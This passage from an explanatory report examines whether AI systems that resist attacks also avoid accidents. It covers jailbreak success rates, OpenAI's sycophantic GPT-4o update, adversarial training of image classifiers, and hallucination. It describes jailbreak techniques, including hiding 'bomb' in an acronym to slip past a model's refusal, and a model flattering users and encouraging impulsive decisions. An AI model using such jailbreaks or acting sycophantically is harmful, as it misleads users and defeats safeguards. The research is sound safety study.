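Evaluators also need to test clean systems, because a positive control doesn't measure $q_0$. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and mixed in eight models without planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without being told which had planted flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). But it also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed a check the researchers had set in advance. Most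 of these described real irregularities that were too small to count. A problem reported by this auditor is therefore much weaker evidence of a flaw than the detection rate suggests, though an audit that reported no problems would be good evidence against one.

### One model, many success rates

The result of even a well-run attack depends partly on the attack itself. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 with automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

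| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One attempt at persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that adapts to replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A tester who used only fixed disguises would have made almost 47,000 attempts on Fable 5 and succeeded 17 times. The adaptive search succeeded about 140 times as often with a sixth as many attempts. The ability to adapt seems to have mattered more than persistence, since about half of the search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step.

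Fable 5 also appears considerably harder to break than Opus 4.8 in the table, but most of its advantage against the search attacks came from not answering. Across the persuasion and search attacks together, Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the search attempts that did get a reply, the success rates were 9.7% against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, Fable 5 kept its advantage even among the attempts it answered.

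This matters for accidents because refusing suspicious requests doesn't make a model's other answers more accurate. A model that refuses more of them will do better under attack, but it will still answer an honest customer's question about a tax form, and the attack score doesn't measure whether that answer is right.

The rankings also depend on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If one is enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1, with a success rate for attacks of 10.4% versus 9.9%. If four must agree, Fable 5.1 does clearly worse, at 8.2% versus 5.8%. Part of that gap may come from the attacker, since Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1. All the rates are lower bounds because the judges saw only replies that an automatic scorer had already flagged.

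Problems like these affect many published comparisons. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first figure was based on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply on each try has about a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, so the two percentages measure different things.

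They also show that a judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Suppose that both systems give harmful replies to half of all requests, and that the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, it catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system would rank as less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

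Some test sets count harmless replies as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics and found only one that clearly broke the provider's policy. Another request on the forbidden list asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it helpfully gets a worse attack score, although nothing has gone wrong.

### An update that passed its tests

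In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, all without anyone attacking it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

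OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before release in unusual detail. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested how its models answered high-stakes questions, such as ones about suicide or health. Other tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users compared it with the old version.

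No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress, not to block a launch. Some experts said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

The tests aimed at malicious users could not be expected to catch sycophancy, since a model can refuse every request for a weapon and still tell someone that a terrible plan is brilliant. The trial in which ordinary users asked real questions also missed it. That trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. In Kaur's terms, a good score may have been more likely from a sycophantic model than from an honest one. If so, the result that reassured OpenAI was weak evidence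 that the model was sycophantic.

One change in the update was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the training and the user trial both rewarded approval, the trial was poorly suited to detecting that the training had gone too far. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, and that hallucination, deception and personality problems can now block a launch.

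## Do image classifiers that resist attack also cope with noise, weather and new data?

Accidents are much easier to study in image classifiers than in chatbots, where they are hard to define or cause on demand. Researchers can add fog to 10,000 photographs and count the classifier's mistakes, then let an attacker alter the same photographs and count again. They have made such comparisons since about 2019, so this is the longest-running test of whether systems that withstand attack also avoid accidents. The large experiments described here all date from before 2025.

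The main defence in these experiments is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it the right label for each altered image. If the inference holds, a classifier trained this way should also make fewer mistakes in bad weather, with a cheap camera or in an unfamiliar place.

### How far away is the nearest mistake?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that mistakes in random noise and vulnerability to attack come from the same weakness. A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, three for each pixel. Gaussian noise changes every number by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the change. An attacker chooses how to change the numbers. We can measure both kinds of change by their length,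 the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and the original image is a distance $d$ from it. Noise moves the image in thousands of directions, but only movement straight towards the boundary can carry it across. That movement follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has.

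Write $\Phi(t)$ for the share of a standard bell curve, one with $\sigma=1$, that lies below $t$. Half the curve lies below 0, so $\Phi(0)=0.5$, and 1% of it lies below −2.33, so $\Phi(-2.33)=0.01$. Noise therefore causes a mistake with probability $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$. Running $\Phi$ backwards gives the distance to the nearest mistake:

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes mistakes 1% of the time, the nearest mistake is at $0.1\times2.33\approx0.23$.

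This is very close compared with the length of the noise. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise across $n$ numbers typically has length $\sigma\sqrt n$, or about 5.5 here. So if one in 100 of these random changes causes a mistake, an attacker who knows the right direction can cause a mistake with a change less than a twentieth as long.

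Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real classifiers, whose boundaries aren't flat. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a classifier was wrong 1% of the time, then used an attack to look for the nearest mistake. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 kinds of object, and most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction.

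In one case, noise with $\sigma=0.08$ made a classifier mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a panda-to-poodle mistake at a distance of about 0.25, and an attack found one at 0.19. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found a mistake at only 0.024, so applying the formula to one wrong label can miss a much closer mistake involving another.

### A guarantee that covers almost none of the noise

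An evaluator would like to use this argument in reverse, to infer from a classifier's resistance to attack that it also copes with noise. Suppose there is no mistake within 0.5 of an image. If the boundary is flat, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ will cause a mistake with probability at most $\Phi(-0.5/0.1)=\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million.

Without the flat boundary, the guarantee offers almost no protection against noise. A typical ImageNet classifier takes in 150,528 numbers for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so the noise has a typical length of about 39, and practically every noisy copy is between 38 and 40 away from the original. The guarantee therefore covers almost none of these copies, and the classifier could mislabel nearly all of them and still satisfy it.

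Even a change in lighting too small to notice can exceed the guaranteed distance. Screens usually show 256 levels of brightness for each colour. Brightening the whole image by one level is a change of length $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255\approx1.5$, three times the guaranteed distance.

The assumption of a flat boundary can fail in practice, as it did on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ford and colleagues tested a classifier that adversarial training had made resistant to small changes. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. In noise that speckles the image, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained classifier seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. This erases small changes, but a change large enough to push a pixel past the cut-off probably switches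 it fully from black to white.

Evaluators don't need to assume that the boundary is flat if they attack the noisy images instead of the clean ones. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that Ford and colleagues used to analyse their classifiers. If at least half of the noisy copies of an image have no misclassified image within a distance of 0.5, then at most $\Phi(-5)$ of the copies can be misclassified, whatever the shape of the boundary. With so many dimensions, any region that contains a noticeable share of the noisy copies is also close to nearly all the others.

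The evaluator would still have to prove that no mistake lies near those copies, since a failed attack might have missed one. When mistakes are common, it's far easier to add noise to some images and count the mistakes. But by the rule of three, confirming a rate of at most 3 in 10 million would take about 10 million noisy images with no mistakes.

Testing on noisy images can also expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had appeared to resist attack only because they disrupted the attacker's search. None improved accuracy on noisy images.

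### Turning noise into protection

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the argument goes from behaviour under noise to a guarantee against attack. Their method makes many noisy copies of an image, has an ordinary classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. If the classifier gives that label with probability $p_A$, and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then no change shorter than

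$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result. With $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the guaranteed distance is 0.23, the same as the distance to the nearest mistake in the earlier example.

The numbers match because a flat boundary is the worst case for this method. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The new cloud overlaps with the old one, which limits how many labels can change. Cohen and colleagues proved that the attacker does the most damage when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. With two classes and a shift of length $\delta$, the right label's share then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\delta/\sigma)$, which stays above half until $\delta$ reaches $R$. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for any classifier.

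In practice, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then by the rule of three, $p_A$ is above 99.7% with 95% confidence. With $\sigma=0.25$, this gives a guaranteed distance of about 0.69. Doubling the distance at the same noise level would take more than 150 million copies, all with the same label.

More noise allows larger guarantees but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the best version for a distance of 0.5 gave the right answer with a guarantee for 49% of images and classified 67% correctly without an attack. For a distance of 3, the best version's figures were 12% and 44%.

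A classifier must do well in noise to earn a large guarantee, so a large guarantee is also evidence that the classifier can handle one kind of accident, random noise. But that evidence comes from its labels on the noisy copies. With $\sigma=0.25$, the noise has a typical length of about 97, while the corresponding guarantee covers a distance of 0.5. Someone who worries only about a noisy camera can therefore learn more from those labels than from the guarantee, though neither would help much with fog.

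### Better in noise, worse in fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared four classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, and the third trained on images with Gaussian noise. The fourth trained with AutoAugment, a varied mix of image transformations that its designers had tuned for accuracy on undamaged images. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier got right.

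| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96 | 87 | 94 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 83 | 92 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 85 | 90 | 71 |
| Snow | 85 | 83 | 88 | 89 |
| Brightness | 95 | 87 | 92 | 96 |
| Contrast | 82 | 77 | 57 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 | 72 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 kinds of damage | 77 | 81 | 83 | 86 |

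Adversarial training helped a great deal with noise, pixelation and some kinds of blur. It also raised accuracy on images damaged by JPEG compression from 80% to 85%. But it nearly tripled the error rate in fog, from 10% to 27%.

Yin and colleagues explain these results by the scale of the patterns in an image. Fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next has a high frequency, and broad changes across the whole picture have a low frequency. Adversarial training makes a classifier ignore fine detail, where much of the damage from noise lies, and rely more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast change. To test this, the researchers added noise of a fixed total size at different frequencies. At the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many mistakes as either the one with adversarial training or the one trained on noise. At high frequencies,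 it made far more mistakes than both.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Training a classifier on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog reduced its accuracy in the thickest fog from 74% to 46%.

Whether adversarial training made the classifier more reliable overall depends on how we average the results. Its mean accuracy on damaged images rose from 77% to 81%. Another common score takes the error rate for each kind of damage, divides it by the ordinary classifier's, and averages these ratios. By that measure, the adversarially trained classifier did 8% worse, mainly because training multiplied errors on kinds of damage that the ordinary classifier handled well. For example, the error rate on brightness changes rose from 5% to 13%.

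Adversarial training raised accuracy by about 4 points on damaged images but lowered it by 9 points on undamaged ones, so whether it helps a user depends on how many of their images are damaged. With the same mix of damage types, it would reduce total mistakes only if more than about 71% of the images were damaged. That might be true of a security camera with a permanently dirty lens, but not of most cameras.

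AutoAugment did better than ordinary training on all but one kind of damage, without losing accuracy on undamaged images. So the most effective protection against accidents in this experiment was training on more varied images, which involved no attacks.

### Training against the wrong attacker

Testing classifiers against a wider range of attacks might reveal weaknesses to conditions like fog. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack. One was the $L_\infty$ attack, the most common in this field, which can change every number in an image by up to a fixed limit. They also used attacks that warped the image or covered it with simulated fog or snow. A score of 100 meant a classifier did about as well as one trained against the attack being tested.

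When the researchers raised the limit in $L_\infty$ training from 4 brightness levels to 16, the score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1. But the average score against six attacks the classifier hadn't trained on fell from 42.3 to 37.5, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.9% to 74.5%. An evaluator who used only the $L_\infty$ attack would have seen only the improvement. Still, a fair amount of resistance carried over to the unfamiliar attacks, against which an ordinary classifier scored 14.0.

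OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of this research, warns that testing with only one type of distortion can create "a false sense of security". Adding a second type may not help if it resembles the first. For example, the $L_\infty$ attack and the $L_2$ attack, which limits the length of the whole change, gave very similar information.

These were still attacks, and they are harder to withstand than bad weather. Kang and colleagues found that light snow arranged by an attacker exposed weaknesses better than heavy random snow. This makes the weather attacks much more useful for predicting accidents. As with the smudged postcodes, a classifier that withstands the worst snowfall a program can draw will also withstand the program's random snowfalls, but the guarantee covers real snow only as far as the program can imitate it.

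### New photographs

Computer-generated fog only approximates the conditions a classifier will face in use. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, including several sets of new, unaltered photographs. One set, ImageNetV2, came from an attempt to repeat how ImageNet's test images were collected. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in a variety of scenes.

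Among ordinary classifiers, accuracy on the old photographs predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The researchers therefore asked whether any classifier did better on new photographs than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They called the difference *effective robustness*:

$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy on new photographs that we would expect from an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy on the old ones. Suppose that ordinary classifiers with 75% on the old photographs usually get 63% on the new ones. A classifier that scores 75% and 65% then has an effective robustness of 2 points.

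This directly tests the ranking claim, that systems which do better under attack have fewer accidents. The correlation between resistance to attack and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, practically no relationship. Accuracy on artificially damaged images was only slightly more correlated with effective robustness, at 0.24. Only training on much more data helped with several kinds of new photographs, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

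Adversarial training did help with two kinds of natural change. One was the slight difference between neighbouring frames of a video. An ordinary classifier may recognise a dog in one frame and miss it in the next. Taori and colleagues scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst in a short stretch of video. Adversarially trained classifiers beat the expected accuracy by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one collection of videos and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, since the small changes between frames resemble those the classifiers were trained on.

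These classifiers were also less accurate to begin with. Among those with one common design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second. The classifiers made more mistakes, though their mistakes were more consistent from frame to frame.

The other kind was a change of style, such as paintings and sculptures of familiar objects. One adversarially trained classifier beat the expected accuracy on these by 22.7 points, and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same classifier without adversarial training. This is the clearest success for adversarial training on natural images. A likely reason is that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on shape and less on texture, and a painting of a dog preserves the dog's shape better than the texture of its fur.

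Comparing 204 different classifiers could hide a benefit if the attack-resistant ones also differed in other ways. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) covered 55 ImageNet models and dealt with this problem by comparing classifiers of the same design with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training improved resistance to attack but reduced accuracy on most of the sets of unusual images. As in the earlier study, more training data helped.

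The ranking claim is more accurate among classifiers that have all been trained against attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 706 such classifiers in *OODRobustBench* and published detailed figures for 20 trained on CIFAR-10. Under attack, these 20 classified between 43% and 71% of images correctly. The more resistant ones usually also did better on damaged and new images that no one had attacked. The most resistant got 76% of those images right, and the least resistant 65%.

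But the more resistant classifiers were also more accurate on ordinary images, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Accuracy was 16 to 19 points lower on damaged and new images than on ordinary ones for each of the 20 classifiers, however well it resisted attack. A buyer could have used the attack score to pick a reliable classifier from this group, but ordinary accuracy would have worked at least as well and is much easier to measure.

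Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether classifiers that resist attack still do so when the images change, and found that they often don't. Under attack, the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers was on average 30 percentage points lower on foggy images than on clear ones. An evaluator who attacks only clear images will therefore overestimate how well a classifier resists attack in bad weather, and will also learn little about accidents.

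### Learning to trust the background

Adversarial training can also teach a classifier to rely on *spurious features*, which usually accompany the right answer but have nothing to do with why it is right. For example, if most boats in the training photographs are on water, a classifier can learn to recognise water instead of boats. It will then do well on photographs of boats on water but fail on one of a boat on a trailer.

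In 2022, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed why training against an attacker can make this worse. They studied a simple model that adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight. If $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's limit, the attacker can add

$$\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q$$

to the size of the model's error. The way of measuring the weights, $q$, depends on the type of attack. For an $L_2$ attack, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an $L_\infty$ attack it is the sum of their sizes.

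Suppose the model recognises boats by their shape alone, with a weight of 1. An $L_2$ attacker can then shift the score by $\epsilon$. If the model instead gives shape and water a weight of ½ each, the attacker can shift the score by only $\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac14}\,\epsilon\approx0.71\epsilon$, because the same limited change is split across two features. Relying on water therefore makes the model harder to attack, but it also halves the score of a boat that is out of the water on a trailer.

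An $L_\infty$ attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting the weight between them doesn't reduce the attacker's shift, which is still $\tfrac12\epsilon+\tfrac12\epsilon=\epsilon$. But if the water signal is three times as strong, a third of the weight has the same effect. The shift then falls to $(\tfrac12+\tfrac16)\epsilon\approx0.67\epsilon$, and relying on water helps again.

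Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, half with $L_2$ training and half with $L_\infty$. They placed each object on a new background, taken from another picture of the same class or from a random class. Moving from matching to random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 9.7% for one ordinary classifier and by 18.9% for the same design with strong $L_2$ training. Nine of the ten $L_2$ classifiers and five of the ten $L_\infty$ classifiers depended more on the background than ordinary ones.

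In a second test, the classifiers had to tell land birds from waterbirds after training on pictures in which 95% of the birds were in their usual surroundings. Putting birds in the wrong surroundings hurt all ten $L_2$ classifiers and six of the ten $L_\infty$ classifiers more than it hurt their ordinary counterparts.

The extra harm appeared only when the background didn't match the object. On ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and similar damage, which affects object and background alike, adversarially trained classifiers lost about the same proportion of their accuracy as ordinary ones. But they did worse than expected on ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints as well as unusual scenes, so backgrounds may be only part of the reason.

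Moayeri and colleagues also created a shortcut on purpose. They gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a slight red tint and most in the other five a slight green one. When the test images had the same tints, the classifier withstood attack better the more reliably the tint indicated the class. In that case, the better resistance to attack partly reflected the classifier's reliance on an irrelevant feature.

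More recent work suggests that the effect can be helpful or harmful. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied artificial data with one real feature and one spurious one. They trained a simple classifier, used it to attack the training data, and trained a second classifier on the attacked data. When the spurious feature was only moderately reliable, $L_\infty$ attacks usually made the second classifier depend on it less. The benefit persisted when the spurious feature was highly reliable if the real feature was easy to learn.

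This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't overturn it, since Wang and colleagues did not test photographs. It is also consistent with the weaker and more mixed effect of $L_\infty$ training on the classifiers that Moayeri and colleagues tested. Developers seldom know how reliable the shortcuts in their own data are, so they can't tell from the theory whether adversarial training will help or hurt. They would have to test their classifiers on images where the shortcut fails, such as photographs of boats on trailers.

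## Do language models that resist jailbreaks hallucinate less?

For image classifiers, the attack and accident tests both counted wrong labels, but jailbreaks and hallucinations are different mistakes. A jailbreak can get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, which it was already able to explain but should have refused to. A hallucinating chatbot makes up information it lacks, such as the birthday of an obscure composer. Any connection between the two mistakes has to come from a shared cause.

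Successful jailbreaks and hallucinations may share a cause. In both cases, the chatbot answers when it should have said "I can't help with that" or "I don't know". If both failures come from too strong a tendency to satisfy the user, weakening that tendency should reduce both.

Finding such a cause inside a model would make the inference more plausible, and showing that fixing one failure also reduces the other would be useful to developers. But a buyer who wants to know whether the model with the better jailbreak score also hallucinates less still needs comparisons between models.

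### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers attribute such guesses to the two stages of a model's training.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the resulting *base model* will make errors even if everything in the collection is true. Their proof uses the model as a judge of statements. Half of the statements are true and half are random errors, and the judge accepts any that the model would produce with more than a certain probability. If the judge is wrong about a share $e$ of them, the share of the model's own output that is false is at least

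$$2e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. So if the judge is wrong 10% of the time, at least about 20% of what the model produces will be false.

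Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. With a billion training examples and $\delta=0$, the correction terms in their theorem lower the minimum only from 20% to 18.9%.

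The second stage, *post-training*, should teach the model to admit ignorance. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded this way.

They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than a share $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right then earns an average of

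$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.9$, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 30% sure would lose six points on average by guessing.

Human preferences can also encourage bluffing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, and models learn to supply it. Post-training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched less closely.

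Some theorists think no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues disagree that hallucination is inevitable, pointing out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the right answer as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know" as an error.

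A model that declines every request gets a perfect score on a jailbreak test and zero on a quiz. A developer who trains for both may therefore end up with a model that consistently declines anything that looks dangerous and guesses at anything that looks like a quiz question. That model's jailbreak score would not indicate how often it guesses.

### An example of each failure in one model

In 2025, researchers traced both jailbreaks and hallucinations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a famous name. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the next word.

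When the model acts as a chat assistant, some features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It had no information about anyone of that name and declined to answer. When they activated the features for a known answer, it named a sport, apparently at random.

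The same thing can happen without any interference. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features for a known answer, even though the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model declined to answer.

The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and told the model to spell out the word and immediately explain how to make a bomb. The model assembled the word letter by letter, and the features that normally lead it to refuse a harmful request stayed mostly inactive. It began the explanation and refused only when it reached a new sentence. When the researchers activated a feature for bomb-making as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse straight away.

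The model hallucinated because it mistook recognizing a name for knowing the answer. The jailbreak worked because the model failed to connect the word it had just spelled with the request to make the thing that word named. Better recognition of disguised requests would have stopped the jailbreak but wouldn't have prevented the hallucination about Karpathy's papers.

These are single examples from one model, and the researchers could trace only part of what happened. They often had to activate features far more strongly than normal to change an answer. The examples also don't show how much the features for "I can't answer" overlap with those for refusing harmful requests. If the overlap is large, training a model to refuse more firmly might also make it more likely to say when it doesn't know something.

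### Neurons that make models too compliant

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence for a shared cause. The researchers studied six open models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. Then they measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer itself, and looked for the smallest set of neurons whose contributions could predict whether the answer was false.

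Fewer than one neuron in 1,000 was enough to help distinguish true answers from false ones. On new trivia questions, the accuracy using these "H-Neurons" was 70% to 84%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the same number of random neurons gave 56% to 68%, so some information about false answers is available almost anywhere in the network. For questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name, the accuracy using H-Neurons ranged from 43% to 97%.

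The researchers then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They tested whether the models would

- accept a false premise, for example by describing a cat's feathers
- adopt false information from the prompt
- abandon a right answer when the user doubted it
- answer harmful questions that came with a jailbreak.

Compliance generally rose on all four tests when the researchers turned up the H-Neurons' activity and fell when they turned it down. Gao and colleagues call this *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth or safety.

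This is good evidence that the two failures have something in common, because the researchers chose the neurons for their link to wrong trivia answers, which didn't guarantee any effect on jailbreaks. How much they have in common is less clear, since in some models jailbreak success went up and down as the neurons became more active. Gao and colleagues also conclude that simply turning the neurons down is not an adequate fix, because a model must remain useful.

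The second test shows why. In that test, a model counts as over-compliant if it accepts a false document's claims, but someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants the model to stick to what the contract says, however strange its terms. A model that relied less on the document might invent more of the summary.

The H-Neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, and in most of the six models, post-training had changed them less than it changed other neurons. This fits the argument that guessing begins in pretraining. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training. If that stage leaves the H-Neurons almost unchanged, it can make a model much harder to jailbreak without making it less likely to guess, so a jailbreak score would be a poor measure of honesty.

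### Are they the same optimisation problem?

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* that hallucinations and jailbreaks are versions of one mathematical problem and that defences should address them together.

For a jailbreak, they use the loss $-\log p(y^*)$, where $p(y^*)$ is the probability that the model gives the harmful reply $y^*$. The attacker changes the input to make this loss as small as possible. For a hallucination, they look at *attention*, which sets how much each part of the input influences each part of the output. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that output $i$ pays to input $j$, their hallucination loss is

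$$\sum_i\Big(-\log A_{it}+\lambda\sum_{j\neq t}\log A_{ij}\Big).$$

It rewards attention to one chosen position, $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it discourages attention to the rest.

This formula has no term for truth. If $t$ is the most relevant word in the question, concentrating on it may well produce a better answer. The formula also describes something a person does deliberately, while most hallucinations are accidents.

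Jin and colleagues' first proposition is that the two losses approach the same value. They assume that attention to every position except $t$ goes to zero, that the model's raw score for every token except the attacker's target becomes negligible compared with the target's, and that $\lambda$ goes to zero faster still.

Even with these assumptions, the losses don't have to match. Suppose the model chooses among 32,000 tokens, the target has a score of 10, and all the other scores have fallen to zero. Models turn scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the target's probability is

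$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+31{,}999}\approx0.41.$$

The jailbreak loss for that token is about 0.9, while the hallucination loss has gone to zero. The two losses agree only if the target's score also becomes very large. Both are then zero because both searches have succeeded, and the loss would also be zero in a successful search for an input that makes the model give the right answer.

The second proposition concerns *gradients*, which show how small changes to the input would affect each loss. Jin and colleagues find that when $\lambda$ is very large, the main part of the hallucination gradient aligns with the jailbreak gradient. But the shared part describes how the input affects the output through attention, so it would appear in the gradient for almost any reply, true or false. The two propositions also require opposite conditions, with $\lambda$ close to zero for the first and very large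 for the second.

The researchers tested both propositions on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models with about 7 billion parameters each that can answer questions about pictures. They used 50 commonsense questions without pictures and ran each search for 80 steps. Both losses fell steadily, and the similarity between the gradients, where 1 is a perfect match, was above 0.93 at every value of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100. We would need a third gradient, such as one for a correct answer, to tell whether such high similarity is specific to these two failures.

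### Jailbreak defences that improve answers

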